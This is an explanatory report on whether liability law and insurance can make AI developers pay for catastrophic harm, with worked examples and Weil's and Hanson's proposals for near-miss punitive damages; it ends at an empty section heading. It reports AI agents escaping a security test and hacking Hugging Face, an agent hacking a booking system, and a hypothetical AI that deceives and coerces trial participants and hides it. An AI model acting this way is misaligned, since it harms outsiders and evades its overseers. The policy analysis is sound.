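# Whether liability and insurance can make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic harm

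## How liability and insurance are meant to make a company pay for the harm it causes

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Insurance is a contract under which one company takes on another's possible losses in return for a regular fee, called a premium. Market economies rely on both to deal with dangerous products, from cars to chemicals, and some legal scholars and policy analysts expect them to work the same way for artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would then take care because lawsuits and premiums would make carelessness expensive. People disagree about whether the law already has this effect, whether it would after reform, or whether preventing harm must fall mainly to regulators. The relevant law is mainly American because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

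Liability addresses situations in which one party gains from a risk and another suffers from it. Suppose a developer sells a model that writes software, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer keeps the subscription fees, while the hospital and its patients bear the loss. A developer that counts only its own costs will spend too little on preventing such attacks. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make the company internalize it, or pay for the harm its activity does to others. The legal scholar Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes this as the core policy problem of advanced AI. A tax could also force a company to internalize harm, and it suits carbon dioxide because one ton does about as much harm as another. Weil thinks liability fits AI better, since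 nobody can readily measure how much risk a given decision in a laboratory adds, but once harm has occurred, people can often trace it to a particular system.

Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, that buyers pay less for a product they know to be risky. This gives companies some reason to make their products safer even without lawsuits. People who don't buy the product can't put this pressure on the company, and they would be most of the victims of an AI-assisted attack.

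### The right to sue

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. Most accident claims are for negligence, under which the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer could be sued for negligence if it gave an AI agent access to customers' computers without checking whether the agent deleted their files.

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbor in January 1944. Judge Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. The barge, the *Anna C*, had broken from its pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed it. Tugs nearby could have kept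 it afloat, but the man in charge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody saw the leak. The court thought it fair to expect someone aboard during working hours, and left the barge's owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand put no figures into the formula, and courts seldom have good ones.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careless. American courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. If they extended it to AI, a developer that had run every known safety test would still owe damages for a cyberattack that its model carried out unprompted.

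Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products, and claimants often plead it alongside negligence. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025), a summary of a panel at the research organization RAND, describes a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies that makes both claims. The complaint alleges that a chatbot did not intervene or give a warning when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Carmakers have faced claims over automated driving for longer but have mostly not paid. The first US jury verdict holding a carmaker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot came in August 2025, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025).

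A claimant who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which is money to cover the loss. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after traveling. Compensation in a case like that is the missed discount. Courts can also award punitive damages, which is extra money to punish or deter. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If a developer wiped its logs so that victims could identify it only one time in four, quadrupling the damages would make its expected payment equal the harm. When deciding whether to award punitive damages, courts usually look for malice or recklessness instead.

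### A $50 million precaution

In Shavell's economic model of liability, x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care is the x that minimizes it. A company that never pays for accidents minimizes x alone, so it spends nothing on care. Under strict liability, the company also pays h whenever an accident happens, so its expected cost is the same as society's and it minimizes that cost by choosing the best level of care.

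Take a developer whose model carries a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A precaution, say round-the-clock monitoring of what the model does for its users, would cost $50 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. That lowers expected harm to $100 million, so $50 million of spending prevents $100 million of harm. If victims always sue and the developer always pays in full, its expected yearly costs are these:

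| Legal rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $150 million |
| Negligence | $200 million | $50 million |

Without liability, the developer would pay for the precaution and save nothing. Under strict liability, buying it saves the developer a net $50 million a year. Under negligence, the net saving is $150 million, because skipping a $50 million precaution that prevents $100 million in expected harm is negligent under Hand's test, and a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing for any accidents that still happen. A company that is sure to pay in full therefore buys the precaution under either rule, but one with far less than $10 billion to lose would consider only the amount it could lose.

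The two rules can lead a developer to different decisions about whether to offer the product at all. Suppose the model earns $120 million a year before any safety costs, and nobody but the developer gains from it. Under negligence the developer buys the precaution, makes $70 million and keeps offering the model, while the victims bear $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it would lose $30 million a year and withdraw the model, which is the better outcome because the model does more harm than good. Shavell's general result is that negligence can produce the right amount of care but too much of the dangerous activity. A court has to measure the harm under either rule, but under negligence it must also work out which precautions were available, what they cost and how far they would have lowered the risk. For AI, even specialists dispute how far a given precaution lowers the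 risk.

### What insurance adds

Few companies would want to carry a 2% yearly chance of owing $10 billion, and an insurer can take on that risk for them. The insurer bases the premium on the expected loss, which for full cover is $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. It then adds its costs of selling policies, handling claims and holding capital against a bad year, plus some profit and a margin in case its estimate is wrong. That margin tends to be wide for a new kind of risk with no history of claims. If the additions come to half the expected loss, the developer pays $300 million a year without the precaution and $150 million with it. The precaution then saves the developer $150 million a year instead of $100 million, which strengthens the case for spending the $50 million.

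This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer gains nothing by spending the $50 million. Moral hazard is this tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. Insurers restrain it by inspecting their customers and by leaving them with part of the loss, through a deductible (the first slice of any loss, which the customer pays) and a limit (the most the insurer will pay). Shavell shows that insurance leaves the incentive to take care intact when insurers can observe care and set premiums accordingly. When they can't observe it, cautious companies end up with partial cover, which preserves only some of the incentive.

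Leaving the developer with some of the loss may not be enough when losses are rare and very large. If the premium ignores its conduct, the developer in the example would have to bear more than $5 billion of the $10 billion loss before a one-point cut in the risk was worth $50 million to it. A $100 million deductible is far too small. Insurers would therefore have to rely mainly on inspection. The RAND panelists thought insurers were well placed to do this by requiring documentation, testing and monitoring from their customers and setting prices accordingly. This was a judgment rather than a finding, and one of the four panelists was a vice president of an insurers' trade association.

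Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to cover their largest losses. An insurer that sells a $1 billion policy might keep the first $100 million of any claim and pay several reinsurers to cover the rest. A reinsurer can afford this because it holds many unrelated risks, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, and expects only a few to lead to claims in any one year. That expectation fails when one event hits many policyholders at once.

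Insurance also changes when a company pays. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, an executive who stays for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before one happens, and may well treat the $10 billion as a successor's problem. The premium appears in every year's accounts and can rise at the next renewal if inspectors find problems. Weil gives this as a reason for making insurance compulsory, since AI companies would then face a cost for the risk as soon as they deployed a dangerous system.

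### What counts as a catastrophe

Liability and insurance handle small AI harms fairly well. When OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, it was clear what had happened and what it cost. Catastrophes are harder to handle, and American states have begun to define them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" from frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must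 involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in share prices does not count as lost property. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 or more people, but the state later adopted California's figure, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the same definition for California, New York and Illinois.

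SB 53 penalizes developers that fail to publish or report what they should, mislead the public or break their own safety frameworks, but it does not make anyone pay for such a disaster. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Avoiding one such penalty would not by itself justify a $50 million precaution. The statute leaves other legal remedies unchanged, so compensation still depends on tort law.

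Harms above the $1 billion minimum vary enormously in size. A large technology company could pay for a harm of a few billion dollars, though with difficulty. A harm of hundreds of billions could exceed everything the company owns, in which case a court's award would bankrupt it and leave most victims without full compensation. Still larger disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, could destroy the legal system. No court could then award damages, so the company would have none to fear. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be too large for any award or policy to cover in practice, and he includes both the harms that would bankrupt the company and those that would end the courts.

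### What has to hold

The prospect of paying changes what a developer does only if several conditions hold together, and partial failures multiply. Consider the precaution again, under strict liability and without insurance. Suppose victims can prove their case four times in five, contracts and immunities block a fifth of those claims, and the developer can pay four-fifths of what the courts award. The precaution now saves the developer about $51 million a year instead of $100 million, barely more than it costs. If managers also underestimate the danger by a fifth, they expect to save only $41 million and reject the precaution.

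1. Someone can sue. The law has to recognize a claim, and the victim has to identify the injurer, prove the cause and find the case worth bringing. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Legislators can create new claims: California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, lets children harmed by companion chatbots sue, or their parents on their behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to state officials.

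2. No contract or statute bars the suit. A business customer may have accepted terms that cap what it can recover. Legislators may also grant immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, the "carrot" of Haykel's title.

3. The defendant can pay. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and has no financial reason to care about losses beyond what it owns.

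4. Managers respond. The algebra assumes people who know the 2% figure, believe it and act on it, even when a rival is about to release a competing model.

5. Insurers price the risk. They have to be willing to sell cover, and able to estimate the loss and to tell careful developers from careless ones. If an insurer charges every developer the same, none of them saves a dollar on its premium by taking more care.

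## The view that existing law and insurance already discipline AI developers

Some officials, lawyers and scholars think these conditions already hold well enough for AI to need few new rules. They made the case most loudly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Amodei asked the government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so they could coordinate. David Sacks, a science adviser to President Trump and the White House "AI czar" until March, replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI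 czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). In a television interview, he objected to companies whose own staff speak of a 10% chance of extinction asking the government to relieve them of liability. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, also reports that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for a July incident in which the company's agents broke out of a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

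Critics of the technology industry make a similar argument. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that AI companies bear product liability for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe ones. Sacks said he agreed with her, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). The law professor Zephyr Teachout, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), thinks liability takes effect long before any trial because "our capital markets won't fund products that carry high liability". She cites cars, which lawsuits made safer, and drugs, where suits over missing warnings exposed risks that regulators had overlooked. She also likes that enforcement is spread among state attorneys general and private claimants, so an industry that captures one federal agency still has to face all of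 them.

Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to discipline AI developers. He told Axios in August 2026 that Congress is gridlocked and that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general" (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey 2026) argues that ordinary liability policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and that insurers will add policies specifically for AI. Cyber insurance also began as coverage under ordinary policies, and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. It changed customers' behavior too. According to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein 2025), safeguards such as multi-factor authentication became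 standard because insurers struggled to assess the risk of cyberattacks in the 2010s.

Few of these people would rely on liability alone. Sacks is open to limited transparency and audit rules, and Teachout wants new safety laws as well. The psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, also supports liability but complains that Sacks and others use it as an argument against regulation. They disagree partly about how dangerous AI is. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Someone who expects mostly ordinary accidents can reasonably accept weaker laws than someone who expects a catastrophe.

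### Negligence and product liability today

A person harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence under existing law. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a harm the law compensates. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI owed care to the owners of computers its agents might reach, that it tested hacking skills in a poorly sealed environment, and that the intrusion cost money to investigate and repair. OpenAI called the breakout unprecedented, which suggests it might argue that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen it. That defense gets weaker with each repetition, and by November California's attorney general had counted 80 known incidents.

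Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that he doubts judges would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the judges think the technology benefits society. Claimants would then have to show that a developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled norms for any of these. Calo still expects negligence law to push developers toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. If he is right, developers have a reason to take the precautions a court would expect, but they can still profit from a model that does more harm than good.

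Many tort scholars also think AI systems are so opaque that claimants will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect, according to an abstract by the law professor Mark Geistfeld on LexBlog. Geistfeld thinks the standard analysis is biased toward strict liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact. This inference works when the accident itself looks like carelessness, as when an agent deletes a customer's files. It helps much less when a criminal uses a model's answer to cause harm.

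Several companies may also share the blame, since different ones may have built the model, hosted it and turned it into the agent that a user set to work. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Courts have said little about this so far, and legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to rely on (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

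A claimant in a product liability case must also show that the AI system is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, does not count services as products, even when a business sells them. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the Restatement's notes record that numerous commentators want software to count as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle by statute whether AI is one.

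The leading ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claim before trial. She held that Character's app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not from ideas or expressions within it. The distinction has a precedent in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher was not liable.

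The same distinction between information and product could matter after a catastrophe. If a model explained how to culture a pathogen, the developer would argue that the claim concerned the explanation, which is information like the mushroom guide's, while the victims would argue that it concerned a missing filter, which is part of the product. *Garcia* offers the victims some support, but it is the decision of one trial judge, who assumed that everything in the complaint was true, and it binds no other court. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several like it on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

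A claimant who gets past this stage still has to prove the defect. In design claims, courts in many states ask whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm. That is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care, so product liability for AI may be less strict than its reputation suggests.

### The suits against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy alleged that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A year later, Axios counted a dozen suits accusing the company of contributing to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. In November 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (Novak Jones, 2026) reported more than 30 suits against the company over a single mass shooting. Neither account reports a verdict or settlement in any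 of these cases, so the central question of whether a chatbot's replies can be the legal cause of a death is still unresolved.

In October 2026 a bipartisan group of eight states also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. On November 16 California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks. It accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety.

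California's case may be the best current evidence for the view that existing law can deal with catastrophic risk. Someone must suffer a loss before bringing an ordinary negligence claim, and can recover only for that loss. If a court accepts a public nuisance claim, it can order the defendant to remove a continuing danger. A win for California would make a company liable under an old doctrine for the risk it created as well as the damage it did. The court has not yet decided whether the doctrine applies that broadly.

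The federal government has mostly issued warnings. On October 9 a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but did not say what would happen to those that failed to do so.

### Which harms reach court

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND compared two public collections, one of 713 incidents involving generative AI and one of 249 lawsuits. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, gives their counts:

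| | Total | Largest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 713 | 599 involving misinformation or deepfakes | 84% |
| Lawsuits | 249 | 150 over intellectual property or improper training | 60% |

The most common reported harm is therefore different from the most common subject of litigation. The two collections track different events, so nobody can use them to work out what fraction of incidents leads to a suit, and RAND cautions that many incidents remain unconfirmed. The mismatch arises because a publisher knows which books it owns, can show that a developer copied them, and can afford lawyers. Someone who appears in a fake video may never learn who made it or with which model, and the obvious defendant is the person who made it rather than the model's developer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that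 merely use AI barely appear in the data yet.

The pattern of lawsuits is a problem for the claim that the law already makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Claimants sue over harms for which they have clear rights and good evidence, and those are not necessarily the largest or most common harms. The number of cases also doesn't show their size, since one copyright suit has cost a developer more than every other known AI case.

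### What developers have paid

That suit ended in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over the company's use of pirated books. The settlement is the largest known payment by an AI developer, and it required no new law. Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026). Anthropic must therefore have paid at least some of the money itself, which is what the theory of deterrence requires.

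Anthropic's copyright settlement is a weaker precedent than its size suggests. It paid about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Few of those authors could have proved a loss of $3,000, but they didn't need to, because American copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant copied willfully, whatever the owner lost. In theory, Anthropic could have owed tens of billions of dollars. Tort law has no such fixed sums, so a hospital that sued over a cyberattack would have to prove each of its losses. The settlement also arose from a decision by Anthropic's staff about where to get books, which is easier for a company to avoid than an unexpected action by a model.

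Other claims are much smaller. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million after an AI-generated search summary wrongly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says it lost $24 million in sales in 2024. Axios describes a much smaller harm, in which an Australian's AI agent, asked to get him into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Nobody would hire a lawyer over a missed class, so the developer won't be sued for that kind of harm unless it happens to thousands of people who can sue together.

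Insurers are probably paying for some AI losses without knowing it. Allianz says that confirmed AI losses remain relatively low, but that it records many as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims. AI ranks second among the risks that businesses tell Allianz they worry about, but is not in the top 20 in claims data, according to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*.

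Some insurers now exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, but RAND found that policies that don't mention AI make up the largest part of the market. That finding supports Abraham and Sharkey on whether policies pay, but it weakens the idea that premiums encourage care. An insurer that can't tell which of its past claims involved AI has no basis for charging a careless developer more than a careful one. Policies that don't mention AI also invite disputes, since nobody wrote them with these losses in mind.

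### Stricter liability in Europe

The European Union will soon make it easier for claimants to win compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Constantin describes this as the choice Sacks recommends. Producers are strictly liable for defects, so a claimant has to prove that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

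The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, injured patients could use the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover its own costs. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use it either.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in claims like these, which fall under the negligence rules of the member states. The European Commission's 2022 proposal did this partly by letting courts presume a link between a developer's fault and what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Riedenstein. Claimants outside the product directive now depend on national laws, which differ between countries.

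Europe is a poor example of liability replacing regulation, since it has both. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine AI companies whether or not anyone sues. European courts will also need some years to decide enough cases to show how the new liability directive affects developers' conduct, because it covers only products released after it takes effect.

### From small claims to catastrophes

The payments and claims described so far have a good deal in common:

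| Claim | Harm | How the claimant traced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt against Air Canada | A missed discount | The chatbot's written answer | Airline held responsible |
| Authors against Anthropic | Copying of about 500,000 books | Known titles in pirate collections | $1.5 billion settlement |
| *Garcia* | One death | Saved conversations | Settlement, sum undisclosed |
| *Raine* | One death | Saved conversations | No reported result |
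| Wolf River against Google | $24 million in claimed lost sales | Text on a search page | No reported result |

None of the cases in the table involved a single event with thousands of victims. The harms were of kinds that happen repeatedly, and each left a written record connecting it to a particular company. Even the $1.5 billion was the sum of many small claims over the same conduct. A child's death is a catastrophe for the family, but the damages are modest next to a large developer's revenue.

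Existing law and insurance could still make a catastrophe less likely, because some precautions help prevent both small and large accidents. Sealing off the computers on which a developer tests its agents would prevent a minor break-in and might prevent an attack on a power grid. Small cases also settle legal questions in advance. After a few rulings on escaped agents, no developer could plausibly claim that it had not foreseen another escape. OpenAI said it was reinforcing its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it published a new policy on disclosing such incidents. By then more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. The threat of litigation may have contributed to these changes, but so may the bad publicity, and no evidence shows how much either mattered.

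How much liability for small harms also protects against catastrophe depends on the amounts involved. The developer in the earlier example could spend $50 million a year on monitoring to halve a 2% chance of a $10 billion accident. Suppose its agents also cause $20 million a year in small losses that victims can prove, and monitoring would halve those too. If the developer expects to pay only for the small losses, monitoring saves it just $10 million a year, so it won't buy the monitoring, even though doing so would prevent $110 million in expected harm. The small losses would have to reach $100 million a year to justify the expense alone. Other precautions, such as paying for books and checking users' ages, do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

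The record supports the view for common harms that victims can trace, but only indirectly for rare and enormous ones. Extinction is the hardest case for the view because, as Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, nobody would be left to sue. Yet Bessent cited a 10% chance of extinction as a reason to keep companies liable. For lesser catastrophes, Anthropic warns investors in its filing that an incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

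Teachout's argument about capital markets is the best reply, because investors act before the disaster. She predicts that a company forced to disclose a risk of catastrophe would find no investors and would not build the product. Anthropic's filing a month later was an early test. The company disclosed the risk and sought investors anyway. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so they have little reason to care whether an accident would do $100 billion or $1 trillion of harm if either would bankrupt the company.

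## The view that liability can work if the law is changed: strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the law could give companies a reason to prevent even accidents large enough to bankrupt them, by making them pay earlier for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that current American tort law can't deal with catastrophic AI risk, because most of the expected harm lies in disasters that nobody could compensate. He proposes two main changes. Developers of advanced AI would be strictly liable for the harm their systems do, and after a near miss they would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe they had risked. He was still promoting these changes in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026)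 advertised a talk on them and on requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

### Liability without carelessness

Courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil uses driving as a comparison. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether the driver could have used a smaller car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

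Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines a developer that does all the standard testing. A criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run an enormous internet scam. Under current law, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Anthropic took a position close to current law in 2024, when it told California legislators that a developer should share liability if its safety plan had fallen short of best practices and a catastrophe occurred. Weil replied that best practices may not be good enough when nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, and he wants a developer in that position to consider waiting.

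Weil argues that strict liability, which already applies to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, should extend to AI. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that training and deploying systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals could meet this test. He considers this a modest step for judges, but thinks they are unlikely to take it unless someone persuades them that AI is that dangerous.

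The step may be larger than he suggests. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, such as gun dealers. Ramakrishnan also expects highly capable models to spread until building them is no longer uncommon. Legislators could avoid both problems by passing a statute, which would override the judges' definition.

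Even under strict liability, a victim would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. In Weil's example, a driver who cuts someone off in traffic isn't liable when a third car hits that person two miles down the road. Developers often say in public that AI systems might pursue aims nobody gave them, but they can seldom predict how a particular system will do so. Weil therefore wants courts to ask only whether the general type of harm was foreseeable.

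### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's second change, punitive damages for near misses, deals with the largest risks. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the company. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would have the developer pay that as well, at $20 million per participant. The company was lucky that the system's faults showed in a small drug trial, because a more capable system might have behaved well until it had the chance to do something worse.

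The general rule is a formula, which Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where S is the punitive award to one claimant. Consider a deployment that carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. The developer should also expect, on average, 0.5 successful near-miss suits, each with $10 million in compensation.

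| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected uninsurable harm at the time of deployment | $1 billion |
| CP | This claimant's compensatory damages | $10 million |
| CT | All the compensable harm to be expected from the system | $5 million |
| EP / EA | How far preventing this injury also lowers the uninsurable risk, relative to the average injury | 1 |
| S | Punitive damages for this claimant | $2 billion |

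The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. The developer expects half a suit on average, so its expected punitive bill is $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. A precaution that halved the chance of catastrophe would save it $500 million on average, even though it could never pay the $10 trillion a catastrophe would cost.

A simpler calculation gives the same figure. If 0.5 near-miss suits are expected for every 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, then 5,000 are expected per catastrophe, and $10 trillion divided by 5,000 is $2 billion per suit. The fewer near-miss suits per catastrophe, the larger the punitive damages in each must be.

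Weil also suggests a shortcut for estimating CT that can produce the wrong award. He says CT should be fairly easy to estimate because the developer will presumably withdraw a system that has misbehaved, so the jury need only add up the harm it has done. In the example, this makes CT $10 million instead of $5 million and cuts the award to $1 billion. The developer's expected bill falls to $500 million, half of what it should be. Likewise, the total award of $2 billion in the clinical-trial example is right only if the developer should have expected one such case. To set the right award, a jury would have to estimate how likely the near miss was before it happened.

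### Why some small harms would cost more than others

The last part of the formula, EP / EA, adjusts the award for how closely the small harm and the large one are connected, which Weil measures as an elasticity. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions lower the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Suppose a model causes two kinds of small harm with the same expected cost. It makes false statements about businesses, and its agents enter other people's computers without permission. Halving the intrusions by containing the agents better would lower the uninsurable risk by 45%, an elasticity of 0.9, while halving the false statements would lower it by 5%, an elasticity of 0.1. The average elasticity is 0.5, so each dollar of harm from intrusions would lead to 1.8 times the average punitive award,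 and each dollar from false statements to 0.2 times. Intrusions would account for $900 million of the $1 billion in expected punitive damages.

This division matters mainly because juries will measure N roughly at best. If they could measure it exactly, the developer would expect to pay N however they divided it. With rough measurements, a developer will work hardest to avoid whichever cases bring the biggest awards. Weil wants the biggest awards in cases where avoiding the small harm also makes the catastrophe less likely. Without this weighting, a developer might spend its whole safety budget on preventing false statements.

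### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, slips out of its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, is less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He reasoned that so many things have to go wrong in the scenario that there should be many near misses for every disaster. He would make owners strictly liable for certain harms and set the damages at

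D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims, and legislators would choose M (above zero) and F (above one). N, which differs from Weil's N, counts how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. If M were $1 million and F were 3, the damages for a $10 million harm involving four of the conditions would be $891 million. With all eight, they would be about $72 billion. Because of M, the damages could be large even if the incident did almost no harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is very likely to kill everyone, said he "could see it actually helping" if the proposal applied worldwide.

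Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. His jury would mostly decide what had happened, which is easier than estimating the probability of an event that didn't occur, as Weil's jury would have to do. Weil told Filan that Hanson's checklist is arbitrary, since it gives every condition equal weight and many of them are matters of degree. He would accept a simpler formula than his own, written into a statute, if it tracked the risk well enough, but he doesn't think anyone has devised one that does.

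### The break-ins of 2026

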